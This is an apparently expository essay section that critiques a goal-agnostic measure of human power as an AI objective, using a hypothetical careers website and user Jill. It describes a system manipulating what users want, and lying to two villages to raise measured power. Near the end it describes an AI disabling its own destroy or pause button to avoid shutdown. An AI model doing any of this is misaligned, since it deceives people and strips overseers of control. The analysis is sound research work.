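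In a small test in the 2025 paper, a robot learned to increase the power of a simulated person behind a locked door, with every open square of the grid treated as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. It did not know which square the person wanted to reach, which shows that a system can be useful without knowing someone's goal. The experiment did not test manipulation, because nothing in the grid could change what the person wanted.

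### Jill's four careers

Suppose Jill could try for four careers: engineering, with a capability of 0.1, teaching, with 1, and nursing and law, with 0.5 each. (Strictly, C reaches 1 only when she has attained the goal, so this ignores delay.) The numbers add up to more than 1 because each assumes that she tries for that career. Her power is

I = log₂(0.01 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = log₂ 1.51 ≈ 0.59 bits

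She wants to be an engineer. Now the careers website removes nursing and law from her options and makes her want to teach. The table compares this with some of the other things the website could do:

| What the website does | Chance of getting what she wants if she tries | I (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.59 |
| Removes nursing and law, and makes her want to teach | 1 | 0.01 |
| Only removes nursing and law | 0.1 | 0.01 |
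| Only makes her want to teach | 1 | 0.59 |
| Raises her chance in engineering to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.81 |

In the second row, Jill loses nearly all her power by the goal-agnostic measure, even though the website would look very successful if its designers judged it by her chance of getting what she wants. Helping her into engineering also increases her power by the goal-agnostic measure, but only because it adds to what she could do.

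When the website changes only Jill's wants, I stays at 0.59 bits, the same as if the website had left her alone. A system that maximizes I therefore gains nothing by making her easier to please. It can't gain by changing what other people want either, because C averages over all the goals they might have. But the score also doesn't fall when the website talks Jill out of her ambition, so, as with path-specific objectives, the system has no reason to avoid changing her wants by accident.

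Some manipulation does lower I, because it changes how Jill would pursue a goal. If the website convinces her that no engineering school would admit her, she won't apply even if she wants to, and her capability for engineering falls to zero. This lowers I by only 0.01 bits, because 0.1 squared is 0.01. Squaring gives very little weight to goals a person is unlikely to achieve, even though one of them may be what she wants most. Because I gives more weight to reliable outcomes, it can even rise when she loses the one career she wants. Moving 0.1 of capability from engineering to nursing makes engineering impossible for her but raises I from 0.59 to 0.69 bits.

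### How many goals is one career?

The goal-agnostic measure has the same weakness as counting options. Suppose a designer lists teaching as ten goals, one for each school subject, and Jill is certain to attain whichever she tries for. The sum of squares rises from 1.51 to 10.51 and her power from 0.59 to 3.39 bits, although her prospects haven't changed. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this distortion and suggest treating every possible state of the system's world model as a goal, so that nobody has to write a separate list. The result then depends on how finely the model divides the world. They warn that poor choices here could lead to "wishful thinking", since a convenient model can make people look more powerful than they are.

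The measure differs from counting when people struggle with long lists. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person picks from k options, each of which satisfies a different goal, and chooses correctly with probability

e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

where β sets how reliably they choose. If β is 2, someone with two options gets the one they want 88 percent of the time, and someone with twenty gets it 28 percent of the time. Their powers are almost equal, at 0.63 and 0.65 bits. Power is greatest with about six options, at 1.09 bits.

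Offering Jill six options instead of twenty may well be kind, but if the options are equally easy to choose and attain, the formula doesn't determine which six to keep. The system could leave out the career she wants, and her measured power would still go up.

### Weighting goals by what people seem to want

Most of these difficulties arise because the measure treats Jill's dearest ambition like any other possible goal. Heitzig and Potham suggest a middle ground, in which the system learns what people want and gives those goals more weight:

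I_w = log₂ Σ_g w_g C_g²

Here w_g is the system's current estimate of the probability that the person holds goal g. A designer could adjust how fast this estimate changes, and so choose anything between a system that only empowers people and an assistant that serves their apparent goals.

Suppose the website always puts a probability of 0.9 on the career that Jill really wants and divides the rest equally among the other three:

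| Situation | Weighted power (bits) | Unweighted power (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| She wants engineering and has all four options | −4.08 | 0.59 |
| She wants teaching and has all four options | −0.13 | 0.59 |
| She wants teaching, and nursing and law are gone | −0.15 | 0.01 |

Changing what Jill wants now raises the score by almost 4 bits. This increase doesn't depend on an error, because the website's estimate is right both before and after the change. The weights also reduce the penalty for removing options. Losing nursing and law lowers the score by 0.58 bits without the weights, but by only about 0.03 bits with them once Jill wants to teach. A system can therefore again raise a person's measured power by making them want what they can already get, which was the original puzzle.

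Slower learning doesn't close this loophole if the system plans far enough ahead, because the weights eventually come to reflect the new wants. A designer could stop updating the weights, but that would bring back reward lock-in. Using statistics about people in general would help on a small website, where one person's change of mind barely affects the averages, but a platform with a billion users can move the averages too.

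Heitzig and Potham suggest the weighting as future work and don't analyze what it would do in a system that can change people's goals. Their unweighted measure avoids the loophole because it doesn't depend on what people want, but for the same reason it can be of little help to Jill.

### False beliefs that increase power

Even the unweighted measure can give a system an incentive to mislead people. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge in both papers that their system might give people false beliefs about one another when the truth would make those people's goals harder to attain.

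Suppose two villages share a lake, and each will limit its fishing only if it expects the other to do the same. Each correctly expects the other to overfish, so both overfish and the stock collapses. A system could falsely tell each village that the other has already cut its catch. Both would then fish less, the stock would recover, and people in both villages could attain more of their goals. The false belief would therefore increase their measured power.

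Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase people's power overall. Their argument assumes the measure captures everything that matters about power. Someone who thinks people lose power when others decide what they may know will reject their argument, and the measure can't settle the disagreement because it counts only what people could attain.

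As a remedy, they propose penalizing the gap between what people believe about others' behavior and what the system predicts. The system would then lose points for lying to the villages and could gain by sharing its predictions. But the penalty covers only beliefs about what other people will do, so it would not apply if the website told Jill that bridges are boring, or showed her only happy teachers until she stopped thinking about bridges.

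### Judging Jill by her earlier goals

A designer could judge the website by the goal Jill had when she first used it. If she decides she wants to teach instead, she stops trying to become an engineer, and her actual chance of becoming one falls from 0.1 to 0. That counts as a loss under her original goal, but the goal-agnostic measure doesn't include it because that measure is based on what would happen if she tried to become an engineer.

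This is the initial-reward objective again, so the website would keep steering Jill toward engineering even if she tried teaching and loved it. Removing nursing and law also doesn't affect the objective, because she didn't want either at the start.

The earliest goals that a system records may already have adapted to what the person could get. A woman brought up to believe that women can't be engineers may never have wanted to become an engineer, so a system that serves her original goals will serve goals already shaped by her upbringing. The goal-agnostic measure does better in this case because, if engineering is closed to her, it assigns her zero capability for it, however content she is.

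The philosopher John Christman looks at how people formed their desires instead of when they held them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on his view, a woman who follows her community's strict religious rules is free in this respect if she knew of other reasonable options and weighed them rationally. She is unfree if indoctrination or deceit produced the same desire. This test distinguishes a Jill who tried teaching and liked it from a Jill who was worn down by her website. But applying it requires a history of her reasoning, which her options and present goals don't contain.

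### Changing one's mind back

The history matters less if Jill can still reconsider. One could measure her ability to do so by applying Heitzig and Potham's formula to her wants instead of her careers, although neither of their papers does this. For each career, let R be the chance that she would come to want it after serious thought. If R is 0.9 for all four careers, the result is log₂(4 × 0.81), or about 1.70 bits. If the website has made teaching seem the only sensible life, so that R is 1 for teaching and 0.1 for the others, the result is log₂ 1.03, or about 0.04 bits. A website that persuaded her to teach but left her as open-minded as before would cause no loss on this measure.

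A person can have a low score without having been manipulated. A nurse who has loved her work for thirty years may be unable to imagine wanting anything else, and a system that tried to maximize her score would keep unsettling her. It would be safer to use the score as a warning, by checking whether a system makes people less able to reconsider than they would otherwise have been. But that comparison requires a baseline, and there is no established way to estimate R.

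Jill must also be able to get the system to follow her when she does reconsider. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) studies how users can steer a system that maximizes engagement. In the model, a user's reflective side decides whether to open an item, and an impulsive side determines how long they stay. Suppose someone wants calm music for work, but she listens to a favorite singer's songs for 30 minutes on average and to calm music for only 10. The system will keep recommending the singer unless she opens those songs less than a third of the time. Each time she skips them, she gives up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later.

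Shirali proves that users who plan further ahead than a critical horizon can steer the system toward what they really want, while other users end up serving the system's objective. This horizon can be long, but a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show lack of interest, can shorten it considerably. This suggests an easy improvement for real platforms. However, the model assumes that users' interests stay fixed during a session. Once Jill wants to teach, she has no reason to click on anything that would bring the engineering videos back.

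The goal-agnostic measure covers part of this ability, because C includes whatever Jill could achieve by giving the system orders. Heitzig and Potham show that their system would sometimes ask for confirmation before it obeys. In one example, where a person makes a mistake 10 percent of the time and γ is 0.99, asking once raises the person's capability for the outcome they want from about 0.89 to 0.96. Asking protects people from mistakes, but someone whose wants have changed will confirm the order.

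In the same analysis, Heitzig and Potham consider a system that is built to give people power but can disable its own pause and destroy buttons. In most cases, it would leave the pause button working but stop people from taking back control completely by disabling the destroy button, because a person who destroyed it would lose its help for good. It might also disable the pause button if it expected the person to use it often or judged its own help valuable enough.

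Pettit's argument about the guard applies here. C assumes that the system will keep following its present policy, so it counts everything Jill can do with the system's help. Suppose she is certain of a teaching job only because the website recommends her to every school, and would have a 0.3 chance without it. Her power is 0.59 bits with the recommendations and −0.74 without them, and the website controls which. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the system should plan as though it had a small chance of breaking down or turning against people at every step. That would give it a reason to make Jill less dependent on it. But if the assumed chance is small, her dependence will barely lower her score. For Pettit, she is unfree as long as the website could withdraw its help at will, however unlikely that is.
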